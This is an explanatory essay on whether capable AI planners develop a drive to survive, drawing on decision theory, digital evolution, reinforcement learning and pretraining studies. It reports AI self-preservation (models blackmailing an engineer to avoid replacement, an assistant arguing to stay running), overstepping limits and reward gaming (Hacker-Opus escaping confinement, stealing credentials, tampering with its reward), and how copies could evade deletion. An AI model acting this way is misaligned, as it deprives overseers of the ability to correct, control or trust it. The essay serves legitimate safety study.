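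Another reader proposed an "oracle" that only makes predictions and gives advice, such as a design for a fusion power plant with a schedule and a list of materials. Someone replied that producing a design good enough to work would take the same skill at foreseeing and getting around obstacles, used in simulation. That is probably true, so the skill can exist in a system whose work ends with a document. The oracle could still do harm if people followed its advice without understanding it.

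### Plans as products

Eric Drexler, a researcher best known for early work on nanotechnology, bases a general answer on this division of work. In *The Resource Frame* (revised January 2026), he argues that people should think of AI as a pool of capabilities to direct rather than a creature with aims. He uses the term "responsive agency" for applying intelligence to a task on request, without pursuing goals of one's own, and argues that it can work at every level of ability, up to "civilizational megaprojects."

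Drexler's model is how large organizations already work. For the factory, several AI systems would draw up rival plans, which he regards as information, not commitments. Other systems would analyse the plans, and the company's directors would pick one or ask for changes. Separate systems with limited authority and budgets would then pour concrete or order machinery, while others monitored progress and reported back. Drexler wants each of these systems to be as capable as possible.

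He also argues that copies of a system can share what each learns on the job even if no single copy persists, so a three-year project does not need a planner that has been running for three years. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, which discusses an earlier report by Drexler, gives the simpler example of a superintelligent Google Translate, which might handle puns in hundreds of languages but would still only translate.

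Drexler accepts that AI systems can pursue goals and that the instrumental convergence argument is correct when its conditions hold. But he thinks those who expect dangerous autonomy must show that it arises in every sufficiently capable AI, while he needs to show only one way of building capable systems that remain under control.

Drexler's arrangement, in which directors choose among plans made by AI systems, is a good reply to the claim that a system able to make large plans must have a will of its own. But Soares claims only that this is likely, and the existence of a safe design doesn't show that people will use it. The directors' choice is also limited if they see only three plans, each ten thousand pages long, and rely on other AI systems to explain them. Drexler acknowledges that his arrangement reduces only some of the risks.

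### The appeal of systems that act unaided

The usual reply to Drexler is that people will prefer systems that don't wait for their approval. Suppose the factory project requires 2,000 decisions in sequence, and a person takes four hours to approve each one. The approvals alone would take 8,000 hours, or about eleven months. A rival that let its system make every decision would finish far sooner.

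According to Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), customers have asked how to build agents that act without direct supervision, and some want to make their existing agents more proactive. Long tasks are also getting cheaper especially fast. On one test of long coding tasks, each solved task cost 78% less with Anthropic's Opus 5.5 than with its predecessor, Opus 5, compared with a 40% saving on ordinary work.

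But the commercial pressure for autonomy applies mainly to carrying out plans, such as by ordering concrete, and to revising them. It applies much less to choosing final goals. If the company's directors approved only the fifty largest decisions, the approvals would add 200 hours, or about eight days, to a three-year project. And hardly anyone would pay for a factory-building system that might pursue a different goal.

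Always-on agents decide how and when to act, which goes beyond answering requests, but they are inactive most of the time. An event such as a message or a timer starts a run, and the agent does its work, saves a record and stops. It can look after a project for months while stopping many times a day, because each run continues from the saved record.

### Must a competent agent maximize expected utility?

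Some researchers have tried to derive goals from competence with a more mathematical argument, starting with Omohundro's example of the traveller driving in circles between three cities. A highly competent agent wouldn't waste resources like that, they argue, so it must behave as if it were maximizing expected utility.

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2019), Yudkowsky says that an advanced machine might still contain inconsistencies that would take too much computation to remove. But people would not be able to spot these inconsistencies, so it could make sense to treat the machine as consistent.

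The argument draws on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. An agent's choices fit the maximization of expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two options, it prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: mixing the same chance of a third option into both sides doesn't change which it prefers.
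- Continuity: if it ranks B between A and C, some gamble between A and C is better than B, and another is worse.

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, points out that nothing in this theorem concerns losing things of value. Linking it to such losses takes a further argument, that an agent which breaks one of the theorem's conditions will accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Thornley thinks this argument fails for the completeness condition.

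An agent might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album, even when a dollar is added to the egg. If it were exactly indifferent between the two, it would prefer the egg with the dollar, so its preferences have a gap. Such an agent might trade the egg for the album, then the album for the egg minus a dollar, and end up a dollar worse off. It can avoid this loss by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It then keeps the album without ever acting against its preferences. *Let's look for coherence theorems* goes on to state the general claim more precisely and prove it false.

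Thornley's result that patient agents will make sacrifices to prevent or cause shutdown assumes that their preferences are complete, with no gaps. An agent with a gap between running for longer and stopping now need not make sacrifices to bring about either.

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, suspects that the argument for completeness works for predicting behaviour, but finds faults elsewhere. One is that nobody has found a series of trades that guarantees a loss to an agent that violates continuity. The nearest case is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a risk of some outcome, whether that risk is 10%, 1% or 0.01%, but this agent still gets something for its money.

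Bales also doubts that competent agents need to be immune to such trades. Suppose Alice and Bob, on a company board, prefer plan X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board, voting by majority, then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Boards like this survive in competitive markets, presumably because few people are in a position to exploit the cycle. Perfect consistency also requires a lot of computation. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the classical theory assumes unlimited computing power, since the agent has to update its beliefs exactly and compare an exponentially large number of possible futures.

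Bales's most damaging objection is that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. Someone who pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot and a third to get an apple back may prefer a banana at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three. By the same reasoning, a factory builder that resists shutdown and one that stops can both be perfect maximizers. To predict whether a builder will resist, we need to know what its utility function covers, which we can't infer from consistency alone.

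A weaker claim is still defensible. Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that these considerations push AI systems towards pursuing goals consistently. Bales agrees that they may bring systems somewhat closer to maximizing expected utility, especially in situations those systems often meet. This push would make the factory builder pursue whatever goal it had more steadily. It would also make a system that valued accepting cancellation accept it more reliably.

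### Ten thousand agents on one problem

When Soares wrote in 2023, hardly any AI system could complete a long and difficult project. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a team of AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. Live Science reported in *'Why would you ruin your career?'* (2026) that roughly 10,000 agents worked for about 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages.

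OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its researchers chose the problems the agents worked on and set separate groups to prove or disprove the statement. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the researchers moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes. They also replaced the model with a more fully trained version partway through and passed useful ideas from group to group. The agents planned, carried out and revised the mathematics, though people did some of the revising too.

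Anthropic gave its agents more independence in a project to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines in 11 days, while a researcher only occasionally guided their priorities. Anthropic's technical report adds that people wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. The agents failed at first because they lost track of the state of the project. They succeeded after moving to a platform that kept a map of the theorems, which they used to decide what to prove next. Much of the persistence that Soares considers essential therefore came from a shared record outside any one agent.

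Both projects are good evidence that AI systems can make very large plans towards a goal people assign. They fit Drexler's account well, but they also fit Soares's, since each team as a whole kept returning to its target until it got there.

They are much weaker evidence about self-preservation. A proof needs no land, permits or scarce electrical transformers, and the obstacles were almost all mathematical. OpenAI kept its agents isolated and monitored them, so they had little opportunity to interfere with the people in charge. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) says researchers know very little about how groups of agents behave in complex real-world settings.

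OpenAI's account mentions no resistance when the researchers replaced the model, but even an agent that cared only about the proof would have had no reason to object, because its replacement was more capable and kept working on the same problem.

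## How natural selection produces survival and reproduction

Living things survive and reproduce because of natural selection. Traits that lead an organism to leave more offspring become more common if the offspring inherit them. This process requires no goal, model of the world or foresight, so organisms can survive and reproduce without first working out that doing so would help them achieve something else.

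The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, uses them to argue that it applies to AI too:

- Variation: individuals differ from one another.
- Inheritance: later individuals resemble the earlier ones they come from.
- Differences in fitness: some variants leave more copies than others.

Suppose that 1% of the programs on a network carry a change that makes them copy themselves 10% faster in each round, and that their copies inherit it. The ratio of changed to unchanged programs starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each round. The changed programs make up half the population after n rounds, where 1.1ⁿ = 99, so n is about 48. After another 48 rounds they make up 99%. The change spreads without any program comparing itself with the others or planning even one round ahead.

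Now suppose that people dislike the change and discard some of the programs that carry it. The result depends on how many they catch.

| Extra share of changed programs discarded each round | Relative growth per round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | Half the population after 48 rounds |
| 5% | 1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045 | Half the population after 104 rounds |
| 10% | 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 | Down from 1% to about 0.6% after 48 rounds |

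People can therefore slow the trend by discarding some of the changed programs each round, but they can reverse it only if they discard more than about 9% of them.

### Copying without planning

Planning and reproduction can each exist without the other, even though humans do both. Chess engines plan many moves ahead but never copy themselves, and bacteria and viruses multiply without planning anything. Experiments with self-copying programs show especially clearly that reproduction doesn't require planning, because researchers can read every instruction and see that none of them does any.

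The biologist Thomas Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, described a simulated computer called Tierra. He wrote a program of 80 instructions that only copied itself, and put it in a memory with room for about 60,000 instructions. Every program received short turns on the processor. The system occasionally changed a random bit, most often during copying. Once the memory was 80% full, a routine called the reaper began deleting programs, roughly from the oldest to the youngest, but earlier if they made many errors.

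About 375 copies of the original program soon filled the memory. Parasites usually appeared within a few million executed instructions. In one case, a single changed bit caused a program to treat a marker in its middle as the marker at its end. It produced offspring of only 45 instructions, which lacked the copying routine. Tierra let programs run each other's code, so these offspring reproduced by using their neighbours' copying routines.

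Ray reports in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that some programs of 79 instructions then resisted the parasites, until a parasite of 51 instructions got past their resistance. Other programs captured the parasites' processor time and used it to copy themselves, which drove the parasites to extinction. According to the University of Delaware Messenger, the smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the original.

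In Tierra, parasites and defences against them came from random errors and differences in copying, though a human programmer would have to plan carefully to write either. But Ray had written the first self-copying program by hand, so Tierra could not show whether copying would start on its own.

Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, started with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes instead. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were commands, so most of each string did nothing. In each round, the computer paired strings at random, joined each pair end to end and ran it as one program, which could overwrite any part of itself. The computer then separated the two halves and returned them to the population, and nothing in the set-up rewarded copying.

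In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds. They did so about as often when the researchers turned off random mutation. But no self-copiers appeared in a minimal language called SUBLEQ, even after billions of executions. The shortest one the researchers could write in SUBLEQ was 60 bytes long, which may be too long to arise by accident. When they added a self-copier to the population, it often spread quickly.

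Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copiers arose mostly because the programs interacted and modified themselves. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same Google team, found that chance alone can produce self-copiers at least as quickly. The researchers built a detector that could identify the first self-copier before it spread. The interacting programs produced one after an average of 5 million tests. Completely random strings took 29 million, but random strings with a higher proportion of useful bytes took only 94,000. The interactions did matter for the spread of self-copiers, which still appeared but did not take over when the researchers restricted how programs could combine copied fragments.

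Copying can begin by accident and spread by selection in programs a few dozen bytes long. These programs contain no representation of a copy, a population or a future, though someone watching them fill the memory might say they were trying to multiply.

### Drives that serve reproduction without aiming at it

Natural selection has produced drives such as hunger, fear and sexual desire in animals with brains, because ancestors with these drives left more descendants. Hendrycks gives the example of male lions, which often kill cubs fathered by other males. The mother is then ready to mate again sooner, so males that do this have more cubs of their own, and they don't need to know anything about genes to do it.

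Such drives can stop producing descendants when conditions change, as Soares's example of birth control showed. Boudry and Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine?* that birth rates have fallen sharply in country after country, usually some time after infant deaths fell. Humans are the best planners evolution has produced, and many use that skill to have fewer children. Better planning does not make reproduction the goal, even in a species shaped by billions of years of selection.

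Natural selection favours survival only when it leads to more copies. Boudry and Friederich mention social insects that die defending their hive and parents who risk their lives for their offspring. In Tierra, the reaper eventually deleted every program, however successful its descendants were. Selection therefore favours reproduction more directly than survival. A planner's goals, by contrast, more often give it a reason to survive than to multiply.

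Tierra's programs also adapted, becoming shorter and faster over many generations, although none of them was improving itself.

A planner that acquired drives through selection could plan how to satisfy them, as people do. Zador and LeCun's point that machines never evolved a survival instinct is therefore reassuring only if AI systems are not under the kind of selection that produces one.

### Does competition select for selfish AI?

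Hendrycks argues that AI development is likely to meet all three of Lewontin's conditions. Companies adapt AI systems to different tasks, which provides variation. They base new systems on old ones or imitate their rivals' designs, which provides inheritance. And successful systems spread, while others fall out of use.

Hendrycks expects competition to favour systems with weak constraints. One company might tell its system not to get caught breaking the law, while a more responsible rival tells its system never to break the law. The first system has more options, so it will sometimes do better, and other companies may copy it. Systems that persuade people not to deactivate them, or that become essential to power grids and financial systems, would also last longer. Software can change so quickly that many generations might pass within minutes.

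The argument depends heavily on a broad definition of "selfish". Hendrycks uses the word for behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. Automating a person's job often counts. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also counts helping people develop AI that is more intelligent but that they understand less well. A program that takes over a company's invoicing could be selfish in this sense and still do nothing to avoid being switched off, so the spread of such programs would be poor evidence that AI systems were acquiring a drive to survive.

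Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing, so friendliness has spread in many breeds. They argue that what matters is who controls reproduction. OpenAI's GPT-5 exists because people decided what to build, keep and release, not because GPT-4 competed in the wild and made slightly different copies of itself.

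They add that AI developers borrow ideas across competing lines of systems and make large changes deliberately, whereas in nature most animals inherit only from their parents and change in small, undirected steps. Market competition can also make products safer. Airlines and aircraft makers compete intensely, and flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators demand it.

Domesticated systems can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs for aggression, and an army could do the same with AI. But such a system would be dangerous because its makers wanted it to attack someone, and they would have no reason to want it to resist their orders.

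The comparison with dogs is a good answer to the claim that competition alone produces a survival instinct. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) observes that cattle and pigs still struggle against slaughter after thousands of years of breeding, because domestication has not erased the instinct they inherited from wild ancestors. AI systems have no wild ancestors to inherit such an instinct from, although language models can imitate the behaviour of people, who did inherit it.

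The main weakness of the comparison is that breeders can select only against what they notice. They would notice a plane crash, but they might miss a system that behaves well only during tests. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would have to be selfish already to hide its selfishness, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. That is right for deliberate deception, but a variant could also pass the tests by luck and then spread because nobody discarded it. In the earlier example, this is the difference between discarding 10% of the changed programs and discarding 5%.

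### Many breeders with different aims

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in 2026 on what they call evolvable AI. In the abstract, reproduced by The Living Library, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction and decide what counts as success, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment.

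Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, quotes and answers objections to comparing AI systems with domestic animals. One objection is that people breed animals for traits such as fur colour or milk, which hardly affect how easy the animals are to control, but select AI systems for intelligence. Boudry replies that people have selected chess computers for greater ability for decades without the computers becoming harder to control. This is weak evidence, since a chess computer cannot represent anyone trying to control it.

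Another objection is that no single breeder is in charge. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose makers have published its parameters, and some users may select for systems that attract attention or evade filters. Boudry answers that thousands of farmers and dog owners also bred crops and dogs without a central plan. When many breeders have different tastes, AI systems are less likely to all develop in the same direction. If criminals breed harmful systems, the harm still comes from human intentions.

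Boudry is right that this is still breeding, but breeders can spread traits they never set out to spread. Darwin called this unconscious selection. Suppose that users delete most chatbots within a month but keep the ones that sound hurt when someone mentions deleting them. If developers base their next products on the chatbots that users keep longest, this behavior will become more common, even though nobody intended it. The chatbots would not have to plan or understand deletion. So if people's choices happen to reward behavior that helps chatbots survive, human control over copying does not prevent selection for that behavior.

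### What training selects

Drexler argues in *The Resource Frame* that training differs from evolution at a more basic level. In evolution, an organism that fails to reproduce contributes nothing to later generations. In training, an algorithm measures how badly a model performs a task and slightly changes its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the error. Even a poor version therefore provides information that improves the next one. The measure of success is how well the model performs the task, not whether any particular system lasts.

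Evolution requires reproduction because organisms die. Reproduction is optional for AI, since people can copy a system, update it or start it up when they need it. Drexler adds that training a system to win a game does not train it to want to play often, or at all. AlphaZero's training fits this description because it scored only the results of games.

This is a strong reason to doubt that training produces a survival drive the way evolution did. It does not cover what happens after training, when companies choose which finished models to keep, copy and develop further. Hendrycks's argument is mainly about those choices. Drexler thinks these choices also resemble animal breeding, because people select systems that are useful and pleasing. He worries that pleasing systems could do harm, as social media algorithms do when they hold people's attention with divisive material.

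Training can reward survival even when the measure of success doesn't include it. If a simulated robot must keep its battery charged to complete a task, training will favour parameters that keep it charged. The robot might learn to do this only as part of the task, or it might learn to pursue it more widely.

### From breeding to wild selection

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could evolve a drive to survive and dominate if they "went feral", reproducing and competing for many generations without human supervision. For this to happen, the systems would have to copy themselves without people choosing which ones get copied, and the copies would have to inherit differences that affected how well they spread.

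Scarce resources would make the competition harsher. If computing power were unlimited, slow copiers would become a smaller share of the population but could survive indefinitely. If computing power were limited, faster copiers would displace them, and any variant that took computing power from others or avoided deletion would have an advantage.

Computer viruses copy themselves without their victims' consent, but Ray pointed out in 1991 that they did not evolve. A random change to ordinary machine code almost always breaks it, so Ray had to design a language for Tierra in which programs more often still worked after such a change. He also confined his programs to a simulated computer, partly because programs that evolved on real machines might be very hard to eradicate.

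Language models can make changes that are much less likely to break a program. In an experimental system called the Darwin Gödel Machine, a language model rewrites a coding agent to produce a new version, and the system tests that version on programming problems. Successful agents become the parents of later ones. The agents vary and inherit traits from their parents, but Boudry notes that people chose the tests that largely determine which agents reproduce, so he reasonably classes the process as breeding. It would be closer to natural selection in the wild if the agents had to obtain their own computing power and made as many copies as they could run.

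Once such a population existed, trying to destroy it could make it harder to destroy. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compare this to the way antibiotics promote resistant bacteria. Suppose a program has a million copies, and 1,000 of them have a change that helps them escape detection. A clean-up removes 99% of the ordinary copies and half of the resistant ones, leaving 9,990 and 500. The resistant share has risen from 0.1% to about 5%. A second clean-up leaves about 100 ordinary copies and 250 resistant ones, raising the resistant share to about 71%. The population is now far smaller, but if the clean-ups stop there, most of the copies left to multiply will be resistant.

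Boudry expects that some AI systems will eventually escape in this way, by accident or because someone releases them. He thinks the likely result is a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, and he supports preventing the conditions that would allow it. One of his readers added that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. Escaped AI systems would likewise start with the traits people selected.

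Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, welcome Boudry's agreement that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat. They disagree with him about how close it is, and argue that uncertainty is no reason to put off affordable precautions. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want people to keep complete, centralized control over the reproduction of AI systems. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, respond that regulators first need a way to measure when a system has become capable of evolving. They seem right, because a project could move gradually from breeding to wild selection as people handed over more of the copying, the testing and the buying of computing power.

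Boudry and Friederich raise another possibility, that intelligent systems outside human control would direct their own evolution. A planner that wanted to keep its goal could check each copy for changes and delete the altered ones. But checking takes time, so a copy that skipped it would reproduce faster, and the planner would have to catch such copies before they spread. If it succeeded, selection would have little influence on its descendants' goals. They would keep the goals the planner had when it escaped human control, which for a system like today's would come mainly from training.

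## How training can give a planner goals of its own

Ordinary training can give a system goals that nobody chose in at least two ways. One is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and an algorithm strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward, whether or not the developers intended it. Another is imitation. Language models learn from text by people, nearly all of whom want to stay alive, and some of that text is fiction about machines that want the same.

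### What a reward changes

Suppose a robot that comes across a piece of litter either picks it up or drives past. Its neural network computes a score *h* for picking it up, and the robot does so with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ). At first *h* is 0, so *p* is 0.5. If the robot picks up the litter and its trainer gives a reward of 1, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm raises *h* by the reward multiplied by 1 − *p*. This raises *h* to 0.5 and *p* to 0.62. A second rewarded pickup raises *p* to 0.71, while a pickup that earns no reward leaves *h* and *p* unchanged.

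The reward appears only in the algorithm's calculation. The network receives images of litter, not rewards, and could become very good at collecting litter without representing rewards. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that systems trained by this type of algorithm therefore usually won't come to want reward for its own sake.

Turner imagines a trainer who rewards a litter-collecting robot by pressing a button. Eventually the robot works out what the button does. But training has only strengthened its tendency to put litter in the bin, so Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button. A clever robot might even avoid pressing it, because doing so would teach the robot to care about button-pressing and it would then collect less litter. Turner allows that some people value pleasure for its own sake, and that a system trained on very varied tasks might learn to think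 about reward, since reward is what solving mazes and writing sonnets have in common.

If Turner is right, we still need to know what goals a system learns instead. An early example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and dodges enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Di Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places. The agent still skilfully reached the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin. Getting the coin and reaching the end had earned the same rewards in training, so the agent could not have learned the difference from the rewards.

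*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a simple remedy. Researchers repeated the experiment, but placed the coin at random within the last fifth of each training level. The agent then found coins anywhere in a level. The remedy worked because the researchers knew which two goals the agent could confuse in training. Developers who train a system on millions of different tasks may not know what to vary.

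Yudkowsky and Soares expect such mix-ups to be typical. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, they compare AI training to the evolution of squirrels, which hoard nuts by instinct because they had to survive winters long before any squirrel could have evolved a brain able to plan for them. They argue that training likewise favors whatever mechanism improves performance soonest. Their example is chatbots that learned to flatter people because users had rewarded flattery. They therefore predict that a superintelligent system would pursue something so alien that human extinction would be a side effect.

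The analogy supports the idea of stand-in goals much better than it supports that prediction. A stand-in can be close to the intended goal, as it was for the CoinRun agent after the remedy, and nothing makes survival an especially likely stand-in. Stand-ins matter here mainly because developers can't tell from the rewards which goal a system has learned, and so have more trouble ruling out one that would give the system a reason to protect itself.

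### Why training to win is not training to play

Training can favour staying switched on when that helps to earn reward, as with the robot that had to keep its battery charged. Training to win games usually has no such effect. Drexler argues in *The Resource Frame* that this is because rewards are updates to a system's parameters and don't add up to a total that the system values. However many training games a chess program plays, each update only makes some moves more likely than others. No update favours playing more games, because the program never chooses how many to play.

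The result changes if the system makes the choice within an episode, a set of actions that share a reward. Suppose an episode lasts an hour, each win earns a point, and the system decides when to start the next game. If it stops after three wins, it scores 3. If it starts a game every six minutes and wins 80% of them, it scores 8 on average, so training will strengthen a tendency to keep playing. If people sometimes tried to unplug the system during the hour and it could stop them, training would also strengthen a tendency to stop them.

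*Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, compares several goals that could each lead a system to do well in training. One such system, a reward-seeker, wants as much reward as possible in the current episode. It would have a reason to prevent interruptions during the episode, but no reason to mind being replaced afterwards. According to the essay, a takeover by a reward-seeker is much more plausible if the system treats its whole working life as one long episode, because a short episode leaves too little time to take over.

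An influence-seeker wants developers to keep using it, and would give up reward now to make that happen. This is the closest to a wish to survive of the goals that reinforcement learning might add. But it would be preserving a pattern of behaviour, so it might not care which copy survived.

Redwood Research suggests that developers could detect reward-seekers by offering a system full control of its own training inside a sealed-off computer and seeing whether it sets its reward to the maximum. But if developers trained away every reward-seeker they caught, the remaining systems might be influence-seekers, which are harder to spot. This warning about a careless remedy is only plausible, and Redwood Research itself considers it far from certain that training will produce either kind of system.

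### A model trained on tasks with loopholes

In 2026, Anthropic deliberately trained a model to seek rewards. Its researchers used large-scale reinforcement learning on many of the company's real training tasks, choosing ones that a model could cheat on (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI*). They considered this a plausible stand-in for a normal training run in which nobody had tried hard to prevent cheating.

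Besides cheating, the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, escaped its closed environment in simulated tests, stole credentials, and attacked computers inside and outside the simulated company to steal an answer key. It was willing to tamper with its own reward function. It also gave advice on biological weapons and ransomware when a researcher asked.

These results count against a strong version of Turner's claim. A model that will alter its own reward function seems to care about reward itself, although it might instead have learned a general habit of taking shortcuts, including some that involve the reward. Turner's exception for very varied training may well apply, since cheating for reward was common to many of the tasks.

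The same actions are poor evidence of a wish to survive, because a system that cared only about its score would have a reason to steal the answer key even if it knew it would be deleted after the test. But training taught Hacker-Opus to escape confinement and take over other computers, which are skills a system would need to keep itself running if it ever had a reason to.

Hacker-Opus shows what training can do, but it doesn't represent the models people use. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. When other Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises, Anthropic found no sign that they had goals beyond the assigned task.

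### Learning from people and from stories about machines

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of writing. To predict what a character facing death will do next, it has to learn how people try to stay alive. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, but it can still draw on what it learned about people and fictional machines. Drexler calls this the "mimicry channel" and accepts that it can produce survival-oriented behaviour.

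In 2025, Anthropic tested leading models in a fictional workplace where an AI system was about to be replaced and had learned that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the engineer 96% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate among the models it listed, at 79%.

Anthropic said in May 2026 that the behaviour originally came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. On the simplest reading of this, described by The Next Web (2026), the test resembled a familiar story and the model continued it without having any goal of its own.

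*Teaching Claude Why*, a technical post by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), describes three explanations they had considered for a model's use of blackmail in a test. Post-training might have rewarded such behaviour by accident, the behaviour might have spread from training in other skills, or safety training might not have covered this kind of situation, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They now think the gap in safety training was largely responsible. Nearly all of that training had consisted of conversations, whereas the model in the blackmail test worked by itself and used tools.

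In a related test, they gave the model a chance to sabotage cancer research and found that it misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This result fits the explanation especially well, since safety training seems to have shaped the character called Claude more than the model's expectations of AI systems in general.

They also found that further reinforcement learning made models behave better, and took this as evidence that rewards had not caused the problem. That evidence is weaker, because this training used tasks designed to teach harmless behaviour, so it can't show what rewards for coding or other skills had done.

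Kutasov and colleagues then tried several kinds of extra training. The first three rows below give the average misbehaviour rate across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The last row gives the blackmail rate alone.

| Extra training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 22% | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that discuss the AI's values | 22% | About 3% |
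| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas themselves | 22% | About 1% |
| Documents about Claude's principles, and stories about well-behaved AI | 65% | 19% |

The advice worked with about a tenth as much text as the examples in the first row, and the AI in it was never under threat. The advice's effect depended heavily on a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its written principles, and without that step the rate was 19%. So teaching the model why an action was wrong worked far better than showing it another AI declining to take the action.

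The success of the stories shows that text about fictional AI systems can change how a model responds to a threat to itself. It doesn't show that stories caused the blackmail, because a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. To test the cause, researchers have to change the text that a model first learns from.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this with four models of 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They removed most text about AI from one model's training data. For two others, they added documents about AI systems behaving badly or well, which made up about 1% of the text. They then gave the models thousands of questions, each with two possible actions. One of the actions, such as avoiding shutdown, was harmful but useful to an AI with goals of its own. The questions were split into two sets, and the added documents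 described situations like those in the first set but not the second.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Harmful choices, first set | Harmful choices, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

This is the best evidence that what people write about AI affects how AI systems behave. But a model that chose at random would pick the harmful action half the time, so the ordinary model's 45% doesn't show a strong preference for self-preservation. The extra documents about bad behaviour had little effect on the first set of questions and none on the second. Documents about good behaviour had a much larger effect, and much of it remained after all four models went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless,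 the post-trained model that had been trained on those documents chose harmful actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

### Whether an imitated wish is easier to remove

Drexler argues that a learned pattern depends on context and is easier to change than a drive that a whole organism is built around. The blackmail tests support this. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5, trained with their new methods, never misbehaved in them. A wish to survive that a planner derives from another goal should be harder to train away. If the planner is trained not to blackmail but still has that goal and can still see that shutdown would defeat it, it still has a reason to find another way to avoid shutdown.

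However, a derived wish lasts only while it serves the planner's task. The chess robot has no reason to guard its plug after the last game of the year, and a planner that cared only about a factory would let a better planner replace it. An imitated wish needn't serve any task, so it could outlast the task or even interfere with it.

Developers also cannot easily tell when they have removed an imitated wish. Training on dilemmas much like the tests brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero. But the model still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training, so developers who looked only at the blackmail rate would have overestimated how well the training had worked.

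Imitation can also produce a tendency that spreads to new situations. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on answers that argued for keeping an AI system running. Some answers gave the AI's own first-person reasons, such as the loss of its unfinished work, while others mentioned only the disruption to operations. The first-person reasons produced the strongest self-preservation when the models were tested in 36 new scenarios. In one scenario, a university help-desk assistant kept recommending that staff leave it available during an account migration, although the user had repeatedly asked for a short incident note rather than a pitch.

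The assistant only argued its case and didn't refuse or deceive anyone. But a drive is a tendency that appears in many new situations, whatever the task, and these models acquired one from written examples. Giving reasons made self-preservation spread here, as it had made good behaviour spread in Anthropic's experiments.

It can be hard to tell from a model's reasoning whether it imitated a wish or derived it. In one blackmail test, a model with the goal of serving American interests reasoned that it had to act because decommissioning would end its ability to serve them. This is almost exactly Omohundro's argument about the chess robot. The model might have worked it out from its goal or reproduced an argument that people have been publishing since 2008.

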